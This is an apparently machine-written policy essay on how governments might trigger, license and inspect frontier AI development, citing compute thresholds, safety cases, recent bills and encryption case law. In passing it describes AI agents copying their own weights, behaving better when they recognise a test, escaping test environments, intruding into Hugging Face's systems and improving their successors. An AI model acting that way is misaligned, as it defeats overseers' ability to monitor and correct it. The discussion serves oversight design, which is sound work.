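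Engineers estimate training compute, in operations, as roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to predict what comes next. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, engineers count only those.

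Suppose a company plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but 4% below California's 10²⁶. The main advantage of this trigger is that the company can calculate the figure before it rents any chips. An inspector could later check it roughly against the number of chips and how long they ran.

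But the answer depends on what counts as training. After our model has learned from its 40 trillion tokens, its developer trains it further to make it more useful. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites estimates that these later stages use 10% to 20% of a model's total training compute. California's law includes that compute in the total. If the later stages used 10%, the total for our model would be about 1.07 × 10²⁶, which would put the company above the law's threshold.

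Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether repeated work should count twice when a company restarts a failed training run from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release. Lawmakers can settle such questions, and the preamble to the EU AI Act already counts fine-tuning and the computing used to generate artificial training data. But different states may settle them differently, and a company just below a threshold has good reason to prefer the rule that counts the least computing.

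### Why the count is becoming less reliable

The amount of plutonium in a bomb can't fall much below a physical minimum, but the compute needed for a given ability falls whenever researchers find a better method. If better methods halved the requirement every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would take about 6 × 10²⁴ four years later. It would be no less dangerous, but it would fall below both thresholds.

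Developers also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. This can greatly improve a model with relatively little compute. OpenAI used it heavily in o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, even though it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

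Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers, is another way to get a strong model cheaply. The small model benefits from the research and computing that went into the large one, which somebody else often paid for. Even if a law counts the computing used to produce the answers, it will usually leave out the much larger amount used to train the large model.

Finally, a reasoning model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. The extra computing happens when somebody uses the model, so a threshold for training compute doesn't count it. Nor does it count the computing a company uses to run hundreds of small models together on one problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is less dangerous than one large model.

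A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross it with models that are no longer close to the frontier. California's legislators added the $100 million minimum cost to SB 1047 to prevent this.

Compute is still somewhat useful as a trigger for oversight. Companies that want the best model continue to use enormous amounts of it, so a threshold will catch most of the leading developers at some point. That makes it a reasonable way to decide whom to watch, but falling below the threshold is poor evidence that a particular model is safe.

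### Could governments control the methods instead?

If better methods undermine compute thresholds, governments might consider restricting the methods, as they did with nuclear weapon designs. Nuclear secrecy had three advantages. Secret designs were hard to replace with something equally good, officials could recognise dangerous information, and anyone who obtained a design still needed scarce material and large plants. Only the last advantage applies to AI to any great extent.

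AI methods are fairly easy to reproduce. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, almost every other frontier developer, including Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, had reproduced the approach behind OpenAI's o1 by July 2025, less than a year after o1 appeared. Researchers also move between companies and take what they know with them.

Dangerous methods are also hard to recognise. The critical mass of plutonium is obviously relevant to bombs, but a better way to train a model to write software is useful both for building online shops and for hacking. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that publicly describing the algorithms that need protection might itself give away valuable secrets. In the United States, a ban on publishing AI code would probably also face a First Amendment challenge, because a federal court ruled in 1996 that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech.

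The physical bottleneck is more promising, because training a leading model takes so many specialised chips that the buildings and power supply are hard to hide. But chips have many harmless uses, and a developer can rent them. The bottleneck also matters much less after training, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Stolen weights, unlike stolen plutonium, can also be copied as many times as the thief likes.

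As in the *Progressive* case, physical things are easier to control than designs. For AI, this is a reason to focus on large training runs while they still need so much equipment.

### Tests in place of a list

Another option is to regulate models by what they can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, describes capability thresholds as specific abilities that could pose unacceptable risks if nobody takes precautions. An example would be the ability to guide a beginner through making a known biological weapon. A set of these thresholds resembles the list of select agents, because officials or companies name the dangers in advance.

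Developers already use capability thresholds voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 under the "High" capability level for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored its use in real time and took measures against individual accounts. Thresholds can therefore lead to real precautions, although OpenAI chose both the threshold and the precautions itself.

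Testing a model's abilities measures the danger more directly than counting compute does, and it can catch a small model that is unusually good at hacking. But a developer can't test a model before training it, whereas a laboratory can check whether a bacterium is on the list before ordering it. If a dangerous ability appears halfway through training, the company may already have a dangerous model before anyone runs the test.

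Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built on capability levels of this kind. In 2024, Google DeepMind described a partial solution to the timing problem, which was to design early warning tests that a model would pass before it reached a critical level. The gap between the test threshold and the critical level has to be larger than the progress a model can make between two rounds of testing. At the recent pace, the length of software tasks that models can complete more than triples in six months, so a gap that was large enough in 2024 may now be too small.

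A legal trigger based on tests would also discourage companies from testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the rules apply only once someone finds a dangerous property, developers will be tempted not to look for such properties or disclose them. This would be especially harmful because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks. The obvious remedy is to require the tests of every developer above some other threshold, such as compute or spending, so that a company can't avoid the rules by not testing.

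Tests also share the main weakness of the select agent list, since they cover only known dangers. A new kind of dangerous AI ability might spread through several companies' models long before officials agree on a test for it.

### Rules based on the expected result

The July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research classifies experiments by what they are likely to produce and whether that could seriously harm society, rather than by lists. An equivalent rule for AI might cover research with a substantial risk of producing a model that could carry out a major cyberattack without human help, however much compute the research used.

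This works well for projects with a definite aim. If researchers train a model specifically to break into computer networks, or remove the safeguards from one that knows a lot about pathogens, they should be able to foresee the result. The condition about serious harm to society would help exclude harmless work. For instance, safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people so that they can test methods for detecting deception, but the model is too weak to endanger anyone.

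A "substantial risk" test works much less well for a large training run. A virologist usually changes a particular gene and has some idea of what might happen. The developer of a general-purpose model wants it to become better at almost everything, and can't predict with much confidence which abilities will appear. Regulators would therefore have to decide whether large training runs in general carry a "substantial risk". The rule would amount to a compute threshold that requires more paperwork if they decided that such runs do, and would miss the models that matter most if they decided otherwise.

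The most ambitious outcome rule proposed so far is a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, which usually means AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the legislation, which Senator Bernie Sanders and others presented in September. Developers would have to stop before building such a system, so officials enforcing the ban would need an earlier sign, such as a test result or an amount of compute, and would therefore depend on the other triggers.

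Vague definitions cause trouble in more modest proposals too. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that the blueprint's provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which OpenAI left undefined. The institute compares this to a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

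The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) puts defining the harms and acceptable risks first in its list of ten gaps in regulation. That task is partly political, because experts can estimate how likely a model is to help a terrorist but have no special authority to decide how much of that risk the public should accept.

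### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and lawmakers could instead count only spending on computing.

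Ball and Ramakrishnan use financial regulation as a precedent and think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. American law treats many financial institutions differently according to their size, because a bank's products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after selling it, so regulators can approve medicines one at a time.

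The strongest argument for this approach is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm, or hire somebody who sabotages its security systems. It might combine a capable agent that knows little biology with a weaker model that knows some dangerous biology, and neither model would necessarily cross a threshold on its own. A rule that covers the whole company can deal with all of these cases, and with the internal use of unreleased models.

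A spending threshold is also simpler to administer. Legislators can understand budgets more easily than training methods, and the list of frontier companies changes less often than their models. Start-ups would stay outside the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier in 2025, few enough for a small agency to get to know.

However, research can be dangerous even on a small budget. Pathogen laws apply to small laboratories because a vial of smallpox is equally dangerous whoever owns it. AI is different only as long as dangerous abilities remain expensive. A small group could distill a stronger model, download a powerful open model and remove its safeguards, or steal the weights of a better one. Regulators could not detect any of these from the group's spending in the past year.

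A trigger based on the company also doesn't identify which of its projects are dangerous. A developer that spends $10 billion a year may be improving a translation tool while also training an autonomous hacking agent. Unless regulators want to treat both projects alike, they need a further test to decide which one deserves attention.

### Combining the triggers

Some proposals therefore use more than one trigger. A policy outline from Anthropic would define the companies it covers by a combination of computing power, computing cost, test results, revenue and research spending, with an exemption for very small companies. The law's reach depends on whether a company has to meet all the conditions or only one. If it has to meet all of them, the law covers fewer companies, and a developer can avoid it by staying below a single threshold.

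The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill from July 2026, uses compute to determine who is covered and money to determine how much they must do. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, sets out three tiers.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | The above, plus registration, a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit |
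| Very large | $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending | The above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

About five companies would be in the top tier. An earlier draft classified companies only by revenue, so a laboratory with rich investors and no sales could have trained a frontier model without any duties. Under the new version, such a laboratory would at least have to report incidents. But the bottom tier depends on training compute, so a company with a small, dangerous model might have no duties.

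A better approach would probably use compute or spending to decide who must run tests, and the test results to decide which precautions apply. Officials would also need the power to cover a model that falls below the compute or spending threshold, a power the European Commission already has.

### Hazard levels for AI

The rules don't have to be the same for every covered model. Some AI companies have borrowed the idea of biosafety levels. A version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in 2024 defined "AI safety levels" loosely modelled on them. Each level corresponded to more dangerous capabilities than the one below it and required stricter security and operating procedures.

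The important difference is that an AI company defines its own safety levels and decides which one applies to its model, while a university can't write its own definition of biosafety level 3.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, would have the government define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each. The levels would be modelled on biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories, and would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and safeguards, and independent federal examiners would check the safeguards.

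The proposal sensibly calls for testing the levels against real incidents. If a draft scale had put OpenAI's internal prototype in the lowest category shortly before it entered Hugging Face's systems, officials would know that the scale was flawed.

The Department of Energy generally disregards containment when it sets a facility's hazard category. For AI, this would mean testing a model without its trained refusals and filters, because a thief who had the weights could remove them. Otherwise, a company might get a lower category by citing safeguards that would be gone after a theft, which is the situation the category is supposed to describe.

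Biosafety levels depend on the work as well as the microbe, and AI levels should probably do the same. A model that answers questions in a chat window is less dangerous than the same model with hacking tools and a badly configured internet connection. A model can be excellent at hacking and mediocre at biology, so a single overall rating could hide what inspectors most need to know. Separate ratings for each kind of danger would be more informative, but they would take more work.

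The proposal allows six months for publishing the levels, which looks optimistic. Engineers can estimate how far radioactive material would spread after an accident, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring a model's abilities in hacking or in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, let alone for measuring loss of control. Agencies could still produce a rough scale in that time if they started from the companies' existing thresholds and expected to revise it.

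### AI that improves AI

The hardest research to define is the use of AI to build better AI. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which a model helps create a more capable successor, which then helps create the next, until development moves too fast for people to supervise. Some campaigners and politicians want to pause or prohibit it.

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, objects that without a clear and enforceable definition, nobody can tell what a ban would prohibit. He distinguishes between an AI system that makes a limited improvement and one that improves the process for making further improvements. The distinction is clear in theory, but ordinary research falls between the two. Consider these cases:

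- An engineer uses a coding agent to speed up part of the training software.
- An agent runs a hundred small experiments on training methods and selects the best result.
- A model proposes a new design for its successor, and people decide to adopt it.
- A group of agents plans, runs and evaluates the successor's training without a person approving each step.

Almost everyone who fears recursive self-improvement would include the last case, and a rule that included the first would cover a lot of routine programming. The middle two are harder to classify. Selecting the best of a hundred experiments is ordinary automation, but if the winning method also makes the next agent better at running experiments, the improvement compounds.

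Lorica says openly that it is cautious about new regulation and thinks an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely. But the Institute for Security and Technology, which takes the need for a federal regime more seriously, also finds that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's blueprint would leave CAISI, the government's testing centre, to develop a measure later with the companies it would apply to.

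One possible definition is based on speed. The rules might apply when AI doubles the pace of a company's research progress. This is close to what people worry about, but it requires knowing how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. Even METR's estimate for Anthropic relied on internal data that outsiders mostly can't check.

Another definition would depend on whether a person approves each important step. That is easier to write into law, but a tired researcher can easily meet the requirement by approving dozens of changes in a morning without understanding any of them.

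A more enforceable definition would be based on what the company allows the model to do. The rules could apply when a model above a certain hazard level is allowed to change the code that trains its successor, start a large training run, or decide whether the results are good enough to use. Computer systems can record these permissions, so an inspector wouldn't have to decide what counts as self-improvement. Pathogen law does something similar when it controls who has access to a microbe instead of trying to judge every scientist's intentions.

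This definition would miss a researcher who asks a model for ideas and types them in by hand. It would also leave a problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. Suppose a regulated model discovers a much more efficient design, and the company uses that design to train a new model with too little compute to cross the threshold. Regulators would have to decide whether the new model counts because a regulated one helped to invent it and, if so, whether models that come from the new model's discoveries count too. A company trigger avoids the question until somebody else copies the design, since all of these models belong to the same developer.

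Lorica finds a ban less practical than a narrower rule that would require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next one. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies release a model to the public for three to nine months first, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to a company's research tools. Even under the narrower rule, someone would have to set the criteria and decide whether a model has met them, and he doubts that the company's own assessment would be enough.

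## Could an AI training run require permission?

Governments could require permission for AI development much as they do for nuclear reactors. They could require it before a large training run, before a company uses the model internally, before the model helps build its successor, or before release. Regulators would have less evidence to go on at the earlier stages.

### What each permit could rest on

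Before a large training run, a developer can show its planned computing, training data and security, and how its previous model behaved, but not what the new model will do. At best, it can offer a plan to pause at set intervals, test the partly trained model, and stop if a result passes an agreed limit. Reactor regulators face a similar problem and traditionally split the decision into a construction permit and an operating licence. An AI regulator could likewise allow a company to train a model without promising that the company may use it.

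Outsiders can test a model by the time its developer uses it internally. But testing a model requires running it, and a permit that didn't cover testing would not have covered the intrusions of summer 2026. The regulator would also need to set conditions for the tests, such as having a second team confirm that there is no internet connection.

A rule requiring permission to use a model to help build its successor would restrict only that use. While the company waited for permission, its staff could use the model to look for security flaws, but not to design training experiments. To get permission, the company could submit records of how the model behaved on less sensitive work and the results of tests for sabotage.

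A release permit would be based on the most evidence but would offer the least protection against theft or internal misuse. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it should face a stricter test than selling access online.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the reforms that followed the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people. The operator chooses its own precautions but has to persuade the regulator that they are good enough. This approach suits AI fairly well because regulators have no agreed list of precautions to impose.

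*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls are strong enough to prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For very powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of other AI systems that have proved credible. The argument from inability is the easiest to check, but it stops working as models improve.

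Suppose a developer wants a new agent to work on its training software and claims that the agent won't copy its own weights to an outside machine. The developer could support this with three smaller claims: the network blocks large transfers, a monitoring system detects attempts, and staff respond in time. As evidence for the second, it might report that the monitor caught 95 of 100 staged attempts. A good reviewer would ask whether a real attempt would resemble the staged ones, because a model, unlike a pump, may behave better when it recognises a test.

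Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An AI safety case would need a sceptical reviewer with the expertise to find mistakes and the power to refuse permission.

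### Amodei's outline

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation on 30 November. He still considers a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". One principle would put outside evaluators inside the companies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describe the others:

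- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block releases, training or internal use that posed "an unacceptable risk to the public".
- A much stronger model would have to wait before helping to build the next one.
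- Capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security hadn't improved to match.

A power to block work is weaker than a requirement for prior approval, because the work can continue unless officials object. Compulsory testing narrows the difference, because it would give officials results to act on.

The waiting period is the most original part. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the proposal for a wait of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could increase substantially. Inspectors could check a date much more easily than they could decide what counts as recursive self-improvement. But the wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by releasing improvements in small steps. The time would also be wasted unless somebody used it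 to examine the model.

Anthropic is voluntarily adopting a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security work. It also delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the 14-day wait is shorter than the proposed 60 to 90 days because AI companies are under pressure to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals.

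Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop whether or not its rivals do, calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six generations of models would delay a catastrophe by only 84 days. His calculation leaves out the chance that testers find a serious flaw during the wait, which could make the benefit much larger. Still, two weeks isn't long to look for subtle flaws, and Anthropic can drop its voluntary rule at any time.

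OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they want shared limits on how capable AI may become, and want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. That would be close to prior approval if someone outside the company judged the proof. The companies haven't always agreed on who that should be. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that the plans Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published by July all supported independent testing but differed on the US government's role.

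### How long a review can take

If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) during a review that lasts t months. For a 90-day review, t is 2.96, so the factor is about 1.8.

| Length of wait | Where it comes from | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic's voluntary wait | 1.1 times |
| 30 days | Voluntary government access before release | 1.2 times |
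| 60 days | Lower figure in Amodei's outline | 1.5 times |
| 90 days | Upper figure, and the target for the federal gain-of-function board | 1.8 times |
| 18 months | Maximum for a decision on a new reactor | 32 times |

A factor of 1.8 looks manageable, because the model under review would be somewhat behind the newest ones but the reviewers' tests would still be relevant. After an 18-month review, nobody would want the approved model any more, and companies would have a strong incentive to avoid the review system altogether.

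The calculation assumes that progress continues at the same speed during the review. If every frontier developer had to wait before using its best model for research, progress would probably slow, and the factor would be smaller. But four 90-day reviews, one at each stage, would take almost a year, long enough for roughly tenfold growth. A workable law would let some reviews overlap or require a full review at only one or two stages.

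### Cantwell's framework

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for governing frontier AI on 7 October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says that the National Institute of Standards and Technology should write enforceable standards, and that companies should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms it meets them. This is prior approval, with an auditor doing the checking.

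The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated improvement and agents that escape from test environments. The last item fits the summer's intrusions better than California's law does. But the audit comes before release, so a model the company kept for itself might never be audited. The framework's standards for "development" could fill this gap if they applied to testing and internal use.

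In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it overrides state laws. Amodei thinks federal law should instead be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states usually free to go further (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

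Londono's argument is stronger for permits than for most other rules. A company can send the same incident report to several states, but it can't obey two regulators if one approves a training run and the other forbids it. Congress could let a single federal agency make decisions on training and still let states set their own rules on reporting and liability.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which should help Cantwell. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation Congress passed.

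### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's plan. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

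The point about custom models is weak, because Parekh describes the plan as covering only companies at or near the frontier. The point about fixed costs is better, since a company trying to catch up would need expensive permits just as it was spending heavily on its first frontier model, whereas Anthropic already has the staff to apply for them.

Amodei's September essay had already drawn similar criticism from the right and the left. Carney's *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), in the conservative Washington Examiner, argued that big business didn't need to capture the regulations because it had created them. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) rejected President Trump's view that no regulation was needed, but also opposed leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

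A confidential bill that Anthropic drafted gives these critics better evidence than the essays do. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

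Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The advocates thought Anthropic's rules would be too weak, while Sacks fears that they would be too expensive. A law could have both faults if it required a lot of paperwork but rarely let officials refuse permission.

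In his November outline, Amodei proposes a lower threshold for blocking a model, opposes broad preemption, and would not let approval protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. It would be odd for a company to design such a rule purely for its own benefit.

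### What drug approval can and can't offer

People who want to license AI often compare it to medicine. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines "approval regulation" as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a licence depend at least partly on them. It concludes that a simple copy of approval regulation would suit frontier AI badly, for four reasons.

First, the product is hard to define. A pill has a fixed formula, but a company can give the same AI model new tools or further training. Second, the harms are deeply uncertain, so it is difficult to design a trial that would reveal them. Third, the risks may spread from one system or user to others, whereas a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it. Finally, one company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third put it to use, so a licence for the first company may not cover the stage where the danger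 arises.

Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval entirely. They think governments can learn from other kinds of AI regulation, and that better testing could overcome some of these difficulties. This suggests starting with compulsory tests and reports, then adding permits where the tests prove informative.

An AI law could also borrow the waiting period used in drug law. An American company can usually begin human trials 30 days after it files its plan, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. The agency can also put a trial on hold later. A similar rule for training runs would give officials a chance to object without making every project wait for formal approval. The weakness is that an understaffed agency would let dangerous runs begin because it hadn't reviewed them in time.

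### Models that change every week

A permit for a finished model would go out of date quickly, because developers often update their models. Nuclear law lets a reactor's owner make changes without permission unless the changes go beyond the safety analysis that the regulator reviewed. For AI, the safety case could serve as the baseline for deciding which updates need permission.

A developer could then fix a display error or strengthen a filter without asking permission. It would need permission to let a model change its successor's training code, to remove a monitoring system that the safety case relied on, or to give the model internet access if the safety case assumed the model had none. The developer would record its reason each time it decided not to ask, and inspectors could check those decisions later.

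Further training is harder to classify because small changes can have wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave people. An engineer might reasonably have expected this training to change only how the model wrote software.

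A sensible version of the rule would therefore depend on tests as well as on the developer's expectations. After any further training, the developer would repeat agreed tests and ask for permission if a result changed by more than a set amount. This would be stricter than the nuclear rule, which is reasonable because engineers understand models much less well than they understand pumps.

### Which American laws already apply?

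Existing statutes give the US government some power over frontier AI, though none clearly lets it require a licence for training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial capacity, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act lets the government collect information from industry, but using it to decide who may train a model would be a stretch.

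Export control law can require a licence to send technology abroad or share it with foreigners inside the United States. A January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the most advanced unpublished model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that export powers can have drastic effects. But these powers govern who receives a model, so they would be poorly suited to regulating a purely domestic training run.

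An agency that tried to build a licensing system from these statutes would probably lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Congress would therefore need to pass a new statute stating which models need permits, what standard applies and how long the agency has to decide.

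The agency would also have to give reasons that a court could review. That is difficult if the evidence consists of classified tests or a company's trade secrets, though judges already handle such material in closed hearings.

### The encryption cases

A licence might also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are very suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. The closest precedents are from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it.

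Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued. His case produced the 1996 ruling that source code is protected speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The panel objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no effective review by a court. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

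Other courts gave the government more room to regulate code. When Philip Karn sued, a judge in Washington let officials control the export of a disk of encryption code, even though anyone could export a printed book with the same code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code was protected speech, but added that judges should consider what the code does when it runs.

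No Supreme Court decision settles the matter, but these cases suggest that requiring a permit to publish weights would face the most serious challenge. A developer could argue that sharing a model communicates ideas to other researchers. The government could reply that weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and that their main purpose is to make a machine work. Requiring a permit for training or internal use seems easier to defend, because running chips in a data centre looks more like conduct than speech.

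Congress could reduce the risk by following *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship. The Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and prove its case, with prompt review by a judge. An AI statute with those protections and a narrow definition of danger would avoid the faults that the panel found in Bernstein's case.

### Who could order a halt?

Recent American proposals differ on who could stop a model. Under a Senate bill being negotiated in September, the government could block a release and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge in Washington would have to approve the halt (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). California's proposed Assure Act would let state officials stop training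 in an emergency (AIAIAI.FYI, *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms*, 2026). Newsweek warns that the Great American AI Act, as drafted, could conflict with some of California's proposals (*California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

Requiring a judge's approval beforehand protects companies from political pressure, but it could take too long if an AI agent is already attacking other computers. An official could instead issue an emergency order, with written reasons, that would expire after perhaps two weeks unless a judge extended it. The order would stay in force during an appeal, as an emergency suspension does under Canada's pathogen law. Amodei also wants a defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

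The evidence officials need before they can act matters as much as which official decides. An "imminent" risk to more than 50 people is a poor standard for training, because an unfinished model may become dangerous only after months of further work. Officials would often find it easier to prove that a company had broken its permit by skipping a test, hiding an incident or turning off a monitor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, closed the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because of its operators' conduct.

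Stopping a training run is technically simple. The company saves the weights and shuts down the job, and it can usually resume later from the same point. A short halt mainly leaves chips idle and delays the work. But the saved weights remain valuable to a thief, so an order to stop would also need to specify who may use or copy them.

### Penalties that a rich company would notice

The threat of losing research grants has no force against a private developer that doesn't rely on them. The government could refuse to buy a developer's products, but that would matter only to a developer with large public contracts.

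Small fines have a similar weakness. A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in the amount of California's maximum fine for a single violation in about 26 minutes, and of Europe's in 11 days. Daily fines would discourage it from ignoring an order, and directors might be more attentive if they were personally liable for hiding evidence.

Penalties under American law would also need careful drafting. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil fines. AI developers could claim the same right in some cases, so a regulator that relied only on fines might wait years to collect them.

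Delay is probably the penalty developers fear most. According to Lotz, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suspending a permit for six weeks could therefore hurt a company more than a large fine would. A regulator would also have more reason to be sure of its evidence, since a mistaken suspension could give the lead to a less careful rival.

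## Could inspectors work inside AI companies?

Outside evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but only at the companies' invitation. The companies decide what the evaluators may see, and no law stops them from ending the arrangement. Several American proposals would give inspectors a legal right to enter, like the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors have at power plants.

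The main argument for letting inspectors in is that testing a finished model from outside misses too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face intrusion arose long before release, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every model staff use.

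### What an inspector would need to see

The table compares what an AI inspector would need with what inspectors see at a nuclear plant and at a laboratory with select agents.

| AI company | Nuclear plant | Pathogen laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans, including when the company would stop | Safety analysis and technical specifications | Registration describing the planned work |
| Test results, including those from unfinished models | Equipment tests, which inspectors can watch | Proof that methods for killing pathogens work |
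| Logs of what models do inside the company | Control room and maintenance records | Inventories and access records |
| Protection of model weights and test environments | Site security plans | Locks, barriers, alarms and background checks |
| Staff who can speak freely | Daily contact with operators | Staff interviews and anonymous reports |

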